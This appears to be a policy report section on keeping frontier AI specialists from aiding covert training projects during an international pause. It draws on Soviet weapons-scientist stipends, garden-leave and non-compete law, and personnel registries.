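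History suggests that a few people can start a programme but need many more to complete it. Khan took centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers from the Netherlands to Pakistan in 1975. His knowledge saved Pakistan years, but the country still needed a large workforce and most of a decade to produce uranium for a bomb. Anthropic's founders also had to hire, and the company had about 85 staff by the start of 2023, when the first Claude was nearly ready for release. They could advertise jobs openly, which a covert project can't do. AI agents could make the necessary team much smaller, so a covert project by a few people will probably become more feasible over time.

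The premise about chips is the weakest, at least under a strict pause. The United States and China have the most chips and already have plenty of specialists. If either government wanted to cheat, it would gain more from keeping its own team together than from recruiting foreign leavers. Countries with few specialists would gain more from each recruit, but most of them also have few chips. The dangerous exception is a government outside the agreement that has a large data centre and few experts of its own. If the pause left many chips unmonitored, leavers would have more such places to go.

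Most people who have left AI teams have been easy to track because they announced their new companies and how much money they had raised. Even ordinary former employees can be easy to find. More than ten years after South Africa ended its weapons programme, Buys got questionnaires to 258 of its roughly 400 former staff, using only email, fax and post and without any legal powers. But he didn't reach the rest, more than a third of the total, and people who had moved abroad were probably overrepresented among those he missed. A covert project would also try to hide its recruits.

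Dispersal would almost certainly move some useful knowledge, but on present evidence most of it would go to lawful employers or fall out of use. The serious risk comes from a few senior people and a few possible destinations. Keeping teams together would reduce that risk but not remove it, since the founders of Anthropic, Thinking Machines and Mirendil all left intact laboratories that wanted to keep them. Meyer had also left South Africa's enrichment programme years before the layoffs began, so even generous pay for the remaining weapons staff would not have stopped him from taking the Libyan order.

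## Paying specialists to stay

A retention stipend pays specialists on condition that they stay in a known post and do no forbidden work. The payer mainly wants to know where they are and give them a reason to turn down other offers; their output matters less. A stipend differs from garden leave, which pays people who have left an employer not to work for anyone else.

Stipends vary in who pays, for what, on what conditions and for how long. The table compares three versions, the last of which is hypothetical. The science centres were international bodies that began paying former Soviet weapons scientists in 1994.

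| | Paid leave from an AI company | The science centres | A stipend that follows the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The employer | Mostly foreign governments | The specialist's own government or a joint fund |
| For what | Staying on the staff | Days worked on an approved civilian project | Holding any declared, lawful job |
| Main conditions | No work for a rival | Timesheets, reports and audits | No forbidden work; regular interviews |
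| How long | Until training resumes | Six months to more than three years per project | A fixed term, with a review |

### Why staff might resist a pause

The LessWrong post *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, from before 2025, made an early case for paying staff. It argues that a sudden pause could set off a revolt like the one at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman, nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Capabilities researchers would be well placed to lead such a revolt because they have high status and long-standing connections. A company that expected this would have a strong reason never to pause.

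The post's remedies include early warning, perhaps from an internal prediction market on the chance of a pause, and several years of paid time off for unhappy staff. One reply suggested giving every employee a "pause role", a project they would join if a pause began. Commenters disagreed about whether a large company could redirect so many people within days. One pointed out that software companies reorganise all the time, and that people who keep servers running mostly don't care what the servers do. Anthropic's transfer of 150 product engineers in 2026 supports that view, at least for a few months.

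Another reply pointed out that AI companies pay their staff partly in shares or options, which would lose much of their value if capabilities work stopped. Employees would bear much of the cost of a pause and have a personal reason to fight it. The reply recommended paying them mainly in money that would keep its value, and another commenter suggested that companies buy back shares they had already issued to staff. *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab*, another forum post, proposes telling each new hire that the company plans to pause one day and that "the value of your equity might tank".

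During an international pause, specialists would gain little by threatening to join a rival company. Governments would still have a reason to pay them, to keep them out of covert projects and in places where inspectors could find them. Western governments had much the same aim in Russia in the 1990s.

### The science centres

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left many weapons scientists with little pay or no work. State funding for science fell by 75 per cent in three years. According to the National Academies, mid-level researchers were usually estimated to earn $100 a month. Western governments feared that some scientists would sell their knowledge to Iran, Iraq or North Korea. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, which opened in 1994. A sister centre in Kiev funded its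 first projects a year later.

The centres paid people to work on civilian projects, not just to stay. A team would propose a project, such as an anticancer drug, and its own government had to approve the proposal and certify the members' weapons experience. American officials then checked the proposal for scientific merit and military uses. They rejected a proposal for a rocket that would launch several satellites at once, because it could also have launched several warheads. They also recommended against projects on which fewer than half of the scientists were senior weapons specialists.

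GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) reports that senior scientists filled in timesheets and received $20 to $22 a day, tax free, in their personal bank accounts, when the average Russian earned about $4 a day. They could claim for up to 220 days a year, for a maximum of about $4,800. In return, the centres' staff could visit the laboratories, check the records and interview scientists in confidence. But the institutes were entitled to 20 to 35 days' notice of a visit, which gave them time to hide problems.

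By March 2001 governments and companies had put $328.5 million into projects at the two centres, about half of it American. Projects with American funding had employed about 9,700 senior scientists. Estimates of the number of such scientists in the former Soviet Union ranged from 30,000 to 75,000, so these projects had employed roughly an eighth to a third of them.

Of the 6,544 senior scientists on American-funded projects in 2000, three quarters worked on them for 100 days or fewer, and only 207 for 200 days or more. The agreements did not forbid them to spend the rest of the year on Russian nuclear weapons, and auditors had no right to check what else they did. The programme also missed some of the people who mattered most, including those at four biological weapons institutes under Russia's Ministry of Defence, which never sent the Moscow centre a proposal.

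The US Department of Energy ran a similar scheme, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which teamed weapons institutes with American companies, hoping to create lasting private-sector jobs. By April 2007, the scheme had supported 16,770 people and created 2,790 jobs, by the department's count.

In the mid-1990s the American government expected to stop funding the ISTC by 2003, according to the National Academies. But a White House budget review, *Detailed Information on the Nonproliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Expertise Assessment*, shows the State Department's programme for weapons scientists still receiving $52 million to $56 million a year from 2007 to 2009. The Moscow Times (2011) reported that Russia was pulling out after foreign donors had spent $1 billion, and the centre later moved to Kazakhstan. ISTC's *Fact Sheets* list more than 76,000 grant recipients and $569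 million in grants by the end of 2017, or about $7,500 per person over the programme's life.

### Whether the grants changed anyone's mind

For its first decade the programme had almost no evidence about its effect on scientists' intentions. Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, surveyed Russian scientists to provide some. According to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's account of a 2004 lecture by Ball, the survey covered more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12 per cent had applied and been refused, and 38 per cent had never applied.

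About 21 per cent of the scientists were likely to consider moving to a country such as Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field. The share was 12 per cent among those with Western grants and 25 per cent among the rest. (These figures don't quite fit together, since two groups of equal size would average 18.5 per cent.) Scientists who had worked on weapons were as willing to go as their colleagues.

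Ball concluded that "the programs work". The difference is large, but it doesn't prove that the grants caused it. Western reviewers chose whom to fund, and the scientists they chose may already have had more foreign colleagues, better prospects at home or more sympathy for the West. Recipients were also less willing to go than scientists who had only Russian grants, so the difference is less likely to reflect only an ability to win grants, though Western contacts could still explain it. A comparison with the refused applicants alone would have been fairer, but there were only about 70 of them, and the 25 per cent figure combines them with people who never applied.

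The ISTC programme also paid for the survey, so recipients who knew this had a reason to give reassuring answers. And the Ministry of Atomic Energy kept the researchers out of the nuclear weapons institutes it ran.

The scientists' actual behavior is more encouraging, but no easier to interpret. Bellona (2008), an environmental group that follows Russia's nuclear industry, judged that the Energy Department's scheme had apparently worked, because relatively little know-how traceable to Russia had reached hostile countries. But South Africa gave its weapons staff only a few weeks' severance pay, and Buys found none who later helped another country build a bomb, so most of the Russians might also have refused to help hostile countries without the grants.

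Scientists who stayed at home sometimes still passed their knowledge abroad. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe a shift from emigration to the training of foreign specialists at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Nuclear Expertise Being Sold for “Peanuts”* relays a Russian press report of a nuclear scientist who solved problems for Iran's Academy of Sciences by e-mail, at $300 to $500 each. Each answer earned as much as two to five weeks of work on a science centre project. A pre-training researcher could advise a covert project in the same way, so a stipend that only required people to stay in their posts would leave a large gap.

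### Who else got paid

GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined who received the Energy Department's money. On the 97 projects with complete payment records, 3,472 of the 6,453 participants, or 54 per cent, claimed no weapons experience. They received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million in payments. In a separate count, 972 participants were born in 1970 or later, too late to have contributed much to Soviet weapons.

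Part of the trouble was that lists of participants changed after officials had approved them. One project in Russia began with 27 names and ended up paying 152 people. The scheme was meant to steer weapons specialists into civilian work, but it also helped some of their institutes renew their staff. Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes GAO visited said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists.

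The Energy Department replied that its records for all projects showed that most participants had weapons experience. It said projects sometimes needed young scientists to succeed and so attract the older ones, and that only one of the institutes GAO had visited still did weapons work. GAO doubted that the department could have checked all the records in the time it took to reply, and said more than one institute had admitted to some weapons work.

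Neither side could settle the main question, because the figures depend on what scientists chose to declare. Laboratory officials told GAO that Russian law forbade asking project members about their backgrounds, so some may have had weapons experience they did not disclose. GAO also chose its sample of projects by judgement, not at random. In that sample, 60 per cent of the money still went to people who claimed weapons experience. The evidence that institutes used the funds to recruit is stronger, because the institutes reported it themselves and had little to gain by doing so.

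Eligibility would be easier to check in an AI scheme, since companies have payroll records and some publish lists of contributors to each model. But the lists don't show who did the crucial work, and companies would have an incentive to call as many employees as possible indispensable.

### What stipends for AI specialists would cost

Paying each of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at top AI companies $1 million a year would cost $5 billion a year. Each salary would be about 200 times the most a Soviet weapons scientist could earn from the science centres in a year. Western governments could afford to pay those scientists several times the local wage because Russian wages had collapsed, and AI specialists' wages have not.

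Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 suggests what some specialists expect to earn. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, puts the combined stake of about 5,300 employees at $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average. This isn't a salary, since the wealth built up over several years and much of it came from the rise in the share price. Spread over four years, a common period for earning a grant of shares, it would come to about $11 million a year.

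| Who receives it | Pay per person per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 150 key people | $1 million | $150 million |
| 150 key people | $11 million | $1.65 billion |
| 5,000 technical staff | $1 million | $5 billion |
| 5,000 technical staff, if 40% of the money goes to people outside the target group | $1 million | $8.3 billion |
| 20,000 researchers | $1 million | $20 billion |
| 5,000 technical staff | $11 million | $55 billion |

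The fourth row applies the share that GAO found going to people who claimed no weapons experience. The total cost depends mostly on whether governments try to match what people earned before the pause, and they probably don't need to. If a pause closes every frontier laboratory's training programme, the best lawful alternative for most staff will be an ordinary software or research job, so the stipend only has to compete with that.

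The industry could afford $5 billion a year for a while. Anthropic alone took in more than that in an average month in the third quarter of 2026. It is less clear that the money would be well spent, because most recipients would have obeyed the law anyway. If one specialist in a thousand would otherwise join a covert project, that is five people out of 5,000. A stipend that halved the risk would keep out two or three of them over a three-year pause, at a cost of $15 billion, or about $6 billion each. Paying only the 150 key people would cost just as much per person kept out if the risk and the effect were the same. It would be a better use of money only because each of those people could help a covert project much more.

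### Specialists who are already rich

A stipend of $1 million will not attract everyone. Invested at 4 per cent, $44 million would produce about $1.8 million a year with no interviews or conditions. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*, counts at least 400 early hires with $100 million or more. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports an outside estimate of 600, with up to 2,800 employees above $10 million. The wealth is heavily concentrated. If 600 people have at least $100 million each, they own more than a quarter of the total, while nearly half the staff have less than $10 million.

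The main fear about Soviet scientists was that money would tempt them into covert projects, but it is less likely to tempt rich specialists. They would need another motive, such as ambition, patriotism or a belief that the pause was a mistake, and a stipend does little to weaken these motives. They could also fund research themselves, so limits on buying and running chips would matter far more for them than a stipend.

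Much of this wealth would shrink if a pause began. Cameron reports that employees held about 1.8 billion options at an average price of $2.91, along with over 1.1 billion other share awards. At the listing price of $83, that is about $44 million per employee. If the shares fell by 90 per cent, the average would be about $3.6 million. Most people could still live on that, but the employees would have lost $40 million because of a decision by governments, and some would be very angry. Recent hires could do much worse, since an option to buy at a price close to $83 would be worth almost nothing. A stipend would mean more to recent hires than to early employees, although recent hires would usually know less.

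Buying back employees' shares before a pause, as suggested on the forum, has become much more expensive. Buying out Anthropic's employees at the listing price would cost as much as 46 years of stipends at $5 billion a year. But a public listing makes a buyback less necessary, because staff can sell to other investors once any selling restrictions expire. Staff who have sold would have less reason to oppose a pause, and also less reason to stay with the company during one.

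### Idleness, threats and latecomers

Many voters would object to paying millionaires to do nothing. Kennedy doubted in 1962 that a government could keep top scientists working towards tests that might never happen, and several years of paid leave could be worse for morale. The science centres avoided the complaint by paying only for days of civilian work. That system required reviewers, timesheets, auditors and enough worthwhile projects, and some scientists still billed for the days budgeted rather than the days they had worked. Useful work would be easier to find for AI specialists, because companies and governments already have permitted jobs for them, including safety research. The stipend would then only top up their pay.

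Stipends could also reward threats. If Armscor had paid the sixteen former weapons workers who threatened to sell South Africa's secrets, others would have learned that such threats were profitable. During an AI pause, a researcher who threatened to join a hospital or a hedge fund would have no leverage over the government, since either move would be harmless. Only a threat to join a covert project would be worth paying to prevent, and anyone who made it openly would invite a criminal investigation. A greater worry is a group of senior researchers who hint at leaving together but never say where they would go. Fixed rates, published before the pause and the same for everyone at a given level, would leave them less to bargain over.

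The money could attract newcomers, as GAO found at the weapons institutes. A government could limit payments to people who had worked on a frontier model before a certain date. That date would have to fall before negotiations became public, or companies could rush to qualify more people. A fixed date would also shut out anyone who gained dangerous skills later, perhaps on an approved training project, so the rule would need some exceptions.

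### Paying the person instead of the team

The most serious objection is that stipends could preserve the capacity a pause is meant to limit. American officials worried that some science centre projects would sustain institutes that might otherwise have cut back their research for lack of money. Arnaudo notes in *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program* that some institutes in the Energy Department's scheme also supplied technology and expertise for a nuclear power plant Russia was building in Iran, which led some members of Congress to ask whether the aid was indirectly helping Iran's nuclear programme. Similarly, if an AI company received stipends for its whole staff, its frontier team would stay intact at public expense, ready to resume training.

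However, a stipend doesn't have to tie people to their old team. The science centres paid individuals directly, and a government could let AI specialists keep their stipend in any declared, lawful job. A pre-training researcher who became a physics teacher would still be paid for attending two interviews a year and staying out of forbidden work. This would give scattered specialists a reason to stay in touch with inspectors, and the loss of that contact is one of the main drawbacks of dispersal. People who wanted to leave AI could leave, and the old team would gradually lose the working ties that would let it restart quickly. The stipend's conditions would also have to cover advice and teaching, because that is the route the nuclear scientist used with Iran.

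Who paid would matter too, because a government that paid only its own specialists could use the scheme to maintain a reserve for a secret project, and other countries would see little of it. A joint fund could demand the terms the science centres' donors got, including access to workplaces and private interviews. It should also ask for visits at short notice, the right to ask what recipients did with the rest of their time, and other terms those donors lacked. A government planning to cheat could still keep its most important people out of the fund, as Russia's Ministry of Defence did with its biological weapons institutes, but other countries could at least ask why well-known researchers had not joined.

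The payments would need a way to end. The State Department stopped supporting institutes once they could pay regular salaries and find other funding. The Energy Department had no such test, and in 2007 it was still funding 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department considered ready to manage alone. A government could review each AI specialist every year and end payments to those whose knowledge had gone out of date or who had settled into other work. Some would have come to rely on the money, so the payments should shrink over a year or two instead of stopping at once.

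## Garden leave on a national scale

Garden leave is a period in which a departing employee is still paid but may not work for anyone else. Banks and hedge funds use it to stop traders from taking fresh information straight to a rival. During a training pause, a government could impose the same wait on anyone who left a frontier team, whatever their contract said.

Garden leave overlaps with several other restrictions on staff:

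| | When it applies | Pay | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden leave | Before the employment contract ends, usually during notice | Normal salary | Work for anyone else |
| Non-compete clause | After the contract ends | Often none | Work for rivals, or founding one |
| Confidentiality duty | During and after employment, often with no end date | None | Disclosing or using secrets |
| Retention stipend | As long as the person holds a known post | Yes | Forbidden AI work |

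Some companies pay a person during a non-compete, which feels much like garden leave to the person being paid. Legally, though, someone on garden leave is still an employee and owes the employer loyalty, and some laws against non-competes don't apply to garden leave.

### Why a pause makes it attractive

Frontier staff already have confidentiality duties, but these do little to protect tacit knowledge. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), the most coveted researchers bring judgement about which ideas to pursue and experience of running enormous experiments. A researcher can't forget which ideas failed, and it would be hard to prove in court that this knowledge had influenced a decision at the next job. With garden leave, nobody has to prove what the person knows or uses. The leave also separates people from their old team, so the employer isn't paying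 to keep the whole group in practice.

Garden leave works in ordinary competition because the field keeps improving while the researcher waits. If methods become three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the best method a departing researcher knows will need three times as much computation as the newest one after a year.

Garden leave protects secrets better under a narrow pause that lets methods keep improving than under a strict pause that also freezes research. If research were frozen, a secret would still be close to the state of the art after a year.

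Garden leave also means that skilled people are at home with a salary, plenty of time and no auditor to check what they do. A national scheme would therefore need some contact with them.

### What Google DeepMind does

The best-known example in AI comes from Google DeepMind, the London-based AI laboratory. Business Insider reported in April 2025, from interviews with former employees, that DeepMind was using non-competes to keep some British staff away from rivals for up to a year while paying them. Six months was common for people working on Gemini, Google's main family of models, and 12 months applied to some senior researchers. Fortune (2025) also reported clauses of six to 12 months. Google said that it used non-competes selectively and that its contracts were in line with the market. It did not say how many people they covered.

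Some staff disliked the arrangement even though they were paid. One former employee complained to Business Insider that few companies would hire someone who couldn't start for a year, which is a very long time in AI. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote publicly that staff contacted him every week in despair about their notice periods and non-competes. He was recruiting for a competitor, so he had an interest in the matter.

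The complaints continued in 2026. *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes an open letter from Inherent Labs, a start-up that former DeepMind staff founded. Twenty founders signed the letter, which called for an end to non-competes, garden leave and long notice periods. *Burnham to clamp down on 'unfair' non-compete clauses* (Lyon, 2026) reports that finance and large technology companies in Britain often set notice periods as long as 18 months, part of which employees spend on garden leave.

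DeepMind's restrictions haven't stopped people from joining its competitors. Fortune (2026) cites figures from Zeki, a research firm, on the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind over 12 months. Anthropic hired 25 per cent of them, Meta 21 per cent and OpenAI 14 per cent. But DeepMind also employs people in California, where they can join a rival the next day, so these figures don't measure how well the British clauses work.

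### The law where frontier staff work

Many frontier staff work in California, which has the strictest rules against non-competes. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids any contract that stops someone from practising a lawful profession, trade or business, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a company. Since January 2024, section 16600.5 has extended this to contracts signed elsewhere. A DeepMind researcher who moved from London to San Francisco could therefore expect a California court to ignore a British non-compete.

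Garden leave is also hard to arrange in California. Under the state's Labor Code, either side can normally end an open-ended job at will, so most employees have no long notice period to spend at home. A company could write one into the contract, but an employee might argue that it was in effect a non-compete.

The United States has no general federal rule on non-competes. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, issued a ban on most of them. A Texas court set the ban aside that August, before it took effect, and the FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025. The FTC had said the ban would not cover garden leave if the worker remained employed on the same total pay.

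In Britain, a non-compete is unenforceable unless the employer can show that it is reasonable. The Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) says courts are likely to uphold one longer than 12 months only in exceptional circumstances. Many people obey clauses that may be unenforceable, because the loser generally pays the winner's legal costs. About 5 million employees in Great Britain have a non-compete, typically lasting around six months.

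The working paper considers a complete ban on non-competes, a ban below a salary threshold, a limit such as three months, and a combination of the last two. In 2020 the government consulted on making employers pay for the whole period of a non-compete (CMS, *UK Government re-opens the potential for legislating on employee non-compete clauses*). It dropped that idea in 2023 in favour of a three-month limit, which it never introduced. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) notes that the working paper also leaves out compulsory pay.

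On 9 October 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation on non-compete clauses. He gave no detail of how it would work, according to a barristers' note, *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses* (Crane, 2026). On 5 November, *Consultancies vulnerable as government plots non-compete axe* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) still described the proposals as upcoming. An earlier article by Ward-Brennan (2026), *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, predicted that employers would make more use of garden leave instead. That might not work for long, because Burnham also wants to restrict lengthy notice periods. Britain is moving away from the kind of restriction a national scheme would need, so a pause law would have to make an exception for frontier AI staff.

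China's law comes closest to a ready-made model. Article 24 of its Labour Contract Law confines non-competes to senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality, and limits them to two years after the job ends. Article 23 provides for monthly compensation during that time. If the contract doesn't specify an amount, a worker who has complied with the non-compete is entitled under the Supreme People's Court's 2020 interpretation to 30 per cent of their average monthly pay over the previous year, or the local minimum wage if that is higher. A worker can ask a court to end the restriction if the employer is responsible for three months of missed payments.

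| Place | Non-competes | Compulsory pay | Scope for garden leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Void, with narrow exceptions | Not applicable | Small, because most staff can leave at once |
| United States, federal law | No general ban | None | Depends on the state |
| Britain | Enforceable if reasonable; over 12 months only exceptionally | None | Wide, if the contract allows it; reform pending |
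| China | Up to two years, for certain staff | Monthly compensation | The paid non-compete does a similar job |

### Whether restrictions keep people in place

Michigan provided a good test of non-competes in 1985, when it replaced its old competition laws and, apparently by accident, repealed a 1905 ban on them. Employers could suddenly enforce the clauses. Nobody seems to have campaigned for the change, so it is unlikely to have been a response to how often people were changing jobs.

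*Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patent records to compare inventors' job moves in Michigan, which had begun enforcing non-competes, with those in states that still refused to. Job moves by Michigan inventors fell by about 8 per cent relative to the other states, and by about 16 per cent among inventors who specialised in a narrow technical field. Many frontier researchers are specialists of this kind, so the larger figure is probably the better guide.

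Both figures understate the effect on people who had signed a non-compete, because the sample also included inventors who hadn't. If a third of the inventors had signed and the others behaved as before, an average fall of 8 per cent would mean a fall of 24 per cent among those who signed. Patent records also miss some moves, since an inventor who changes jobs and never patents again drops out of the data.

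Later work found similar effects elsewhere. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) found that Hawaii's 2015 ban on non-competes for technology workers increased their job mobility by 11 per cent. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) used a survey of about 11,500 American workers and found that those with non-competes were less likely to move to a competitor, even in states where courts would not enforce the clause. A clear national rule might therefore influence many people without any court cases.

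The most important researchers may be the hardest to keep. *Regional Disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) found that Michigan's switch to enforcing non-competes drove inventors to states that did not enforce them. The effect was strongest among inventors who collaborated more and whose patents had more influence. A national scheme would remove the differences between states, but specialists could still leave the country. Moving abroad is harder than moving from Michigan to California, though a foreign government that wanted a particular researcher could make it much easier.

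All these studies concern ordinary careers, and the restrictions were mostly unpaid. Pay should make people more willing to wait. But someone who wants to join a covert project has already decided to break a more serious law, so the threat of losing a salary may not deter them much.

### What a national scheme would need

No country has national garden leave for AI specialists. The middle column below is a proposal, and the right-hand column shows the closest existing practice.

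| Part of the scheme | Proposal | Closest existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered person leaves a frontier employer during the pause, voluntarily or not | Notice periods in contracts |
| Coverage | Anyone who worked on secret training methods in the previous year | China's limits on who can have a non-compete |
| Paymaster | A public fund, with a levy on AI companies | French, German and Italian rules on compensation |
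| Permitted work | Any job outside AI, and approved AI work that inspectors can see | Non-competes that apply only to rivals |
| Length | Six months for most people and 12 for the most senior | DeepMind's reported terms |
| Recognition abroad | Employers in all participating countries must respect the leave | US limits on Americans' work for Chinese chipmakers |
| Appeal | A free tribunal that decides within four weeks | Britain's rule that the employer must justify a restriction |

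Each person's garden leave should begin when they leave their job. If everyone's leave began on the first day of the pause, the government would itself break up every frontier team and then release all their members on the same day a year later. The law would also have to be in force before the pause, or people could resign while legislators were still debating it. It should cover dismissals as well as resignations, because a pause would cause many dismissals.

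Coverage should depend on what people worked on, not how much they earned. A salary threshold is easy to check, but it would cover well-paid lawyers and miss a junior engineer who knew an important secret. The government would need a reliable list of names to apply the rule.

A public fund is safer than relying on each employer to pay, since a company that has lost its main business may go bankrupt. The levy should rise with the number of people a company sends on leave, because otherwise it could cut its wage bill by moving staff onto the fund. The fund could pay a fixed share of each person's previous salary. German law, for example, requires employers to pay at least half of previous earnings during a non-compete.

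Ordinary garden leave forbids all outside work, which is more than a government needs. People on leave could take jobs outside AI after notifying the authorities. They would need approval for jobs in AI, and the authorities would answer within, say, ten working days. Everyone on leave would also attend an interview every few months.

The terms must not discourage anyone from reporting a violation. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind*, some of the company's employees are contesting lifelong contract restrictions on criticizing the company. Google says it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new hires. A pause law should state that no such agreement can prevent someone from speaking to inspectors.

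The leave could last longer than 12 months. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds and banks oppose UK plan to restrict non-compete clauses* says some leading hedge funds keep portfolio managers out of the market for 18 months to two years. Since 2022, American law has required people who leave certain intelligence jobs to wait at least 30 months before working for a foreign government. But a longer wait makes people more likely to challenge the rule, ignore it or move abroad. It also does more harm to the careers of people who would never have helped a violator.

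Countries that joined the pause could agree to penalise any employer that gave an AI job to a specialist on leave. This would be easier than pursuing the specialist, because an employer has an address, a payroll and other business to lose. The United States and China would both have to override parts of their present law, and Congress would probably have to override California's law explicitly. Countries outside the agreement would have no duty to penalise employers, so participating governments would have to rely on their power over their own citizens. The United States used this power in October 2022, when it began requiring licences for Americans who supported advanced chip production in China. Within days ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers there. This kind of rule can't bind a foreign researcher who goes home.

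Appeals would have to be quick, because a decision after nine months is nearly worthless to someone with 12 months of leave. The government should have to show that the person had sensitive knowledge that was still secret. Each side should pay its own legal costs, so that fear of the bill doesn't stop people from challenging a mistaken order, as it now stops some British workers from challenging non-competes.

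### One engineer in a five-year pause

Suppose a pause lasts five years, and an engineer who ran large reinforcement learning jobs resigns three months after it begins. She spends 12 months on leave and is free to work from month 15, with 45 months of the pause remaining. If governments have frozen research, most of what she knew when she resigned is still useful to a covert project.

In a one-year pause, the same leave would last until three months after training resumed. A government could end the leave early and still have kept her away from other AI developers for the whole pause.

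Garden leave also does more if people leave gradually. Take 1,200 specialists who all leave at some point during the five-year pause, and count the time each spends free of any restriction before it ends:

| Pattern of departures | Free time without leave | Free time with 12 months' leave | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,200 leave on the first day | 6,000 specialist-years | 4,800 specialist-years | 20% |
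| 20 leave at the end of each month | 2,950 specialist-years | 1,880 specialist-years | 36% |

Most of the difference between the two rows comes from slower departures, which a government could encourage by helping companies keep staff on permitted work. But when departures are slower, each year of leave covers a larger share of the remaining time. Inspectors also have about 20 people a month to interview on release, instead of 1,200 at once.

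Keeping the engineer on leave until the pause ends would take 57 months, more than twice China's limit for a non-compete. Leave that long would amount to a long-term stipend on worse terms, since a stipend could let her take any lawful job she declared. A government that expected a long pause would do better to use her 12 months of leave to help her find such a job.

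## Registries of key personnel

When a specialist's garden leave ends, she can take any lawful job, and nobody has to tell the inspectors where she has gone. A personnel registry would close that gap. It is an official list of people with scarce frontier skills, who would have duties such as reporting a change of job. It wouldn't forbid anyone to take a job or certify that they were trustworthy, so it differs from the usual ways in which governments keep track of people:

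| | What it does | Does the person know? | When the person leaves the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel registry | Records who has certain skills and where they work | Yes | Duties continue |
| Licence to practise | Permits work that is otherwise illegal | Yes | The licence can lapse |
| Security clearance | Permits access to secrets after a background check | Yes | Access ends; the duty of secrecy remains |
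| Covert surveillance | Gathers information on what the person does | No | Depends on the watchers |

### What a list adds when people scatter

A registry gives inspectors a baseline, so they could notice if a former pre-training researcher stopped reporting, or if several moved to the same small company. Without one, a researcher could leave a teaching job and disappear, and nobody outside the school would have a reason to ask about it.

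Suppose that 1,000 registered specialists change jobs in a year and spread at random over 2,000 employers. About 29 employers would hire three or more, but only about one employer every three years would hire five or more. Inspectors could easily visit every employer that hired five or more. Real moves aren't random, because large companies hire more people and friends follow each other. Inspectors would therefore have to allow for an employer's size and its permitted AI work. A cluster of specialists at a company with little apparent need for them, such as a furniture importer, would be worth a visit.

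If people on a registry report every six months, a disappearance goes unnoticed for about three months on average. Monthly reports would cut that to about two weeks but require six times as many forms. A registry also wouldn't detect someone who holds a genuine job at a school and advises a covert project by e-mail, so it would mainly help inspectors decide whom to interview.

### What Scher and colleagues propose for individuals

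Scher expects an agreement to require high-risk individuals, as well as organisations, to declare themselves to the authorities and accept monitoring. People count as high-risk if they have the expertise and resources to do restricted research, or if their lawful work resembles it. Scher would also have them submit research plans before starting and results before publishing. He points out that bypassing this process would itself be a flagrant violation. The same reasoning supports a registry, because it is much easier to prove that someone failed to register than that they helped a covert project.

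The 2025 draft treaty doesn't go as far. Under Article IX, which covers how governments would check the research restrictions, each country's domestic agency would maintain "awareness of and relationships with" researchers close to the restricted areas, but the stated purpose is to explain the rules to them. The treaty's technical body would choose the checks, which could include interviewing people who used to do restricted research or now do something similar, and monitoring their employment status. The article doesn't require either check. Individuals wouldn't have to report a move, and no one would have to record who these researchers are. The articles on research and inspections explicitly require only one list of named people, a list of approved inspectors.

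In their commentary, Scher and colleagues argue that top AI researchers are few enough for governments to track a significant fraction of them. That seems right if the relevant group is the 5,000 or so technical staff at top companies. But officials can't monitor the employment status of people nobody has listed, so each country would probably build a registry anyway, with no agreed rule for who belongs on it. Article IX could easily cover far more than 5,000 people, because many academics have also worked on ways to train general-purpose models.

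American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, and the researcher's home state could oversee them to prevent misconduct. Having an official from that state in the room might stop a foreign interviewer from threatening or recruiting the researcher, but it would also keep most researchers from reporting their own government.

### Lists that already exist

The US Federal Select Agent Program, which controls dangerous pathogens and toxins such as anthrax and ricin, is the best working precedent for approving people one by one. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005) explains that, under a 2002 law, a laboratory may not give anyone access to these materials unless the government has approved that person. The FBI runs an electronic records check on each applicant, and approval lasts three years.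 At the end of 2024, 8,902 people at 230 registered organisations held approval.

Very few people fail the check. During 2024 the programme granted 4,210 new or renewed approvals, and the FBI identified 18 people whom the law barred. Seven were in the country unlawfully, six had serious criminal convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment and one had a disqualifying mental-health ruling. Four people appealed and all four lost. The programme also reported 14 security matters to the FBI that year. Eight were apparent losses that it attributed to poor record-keeping, and one was a suspicious e-mail.

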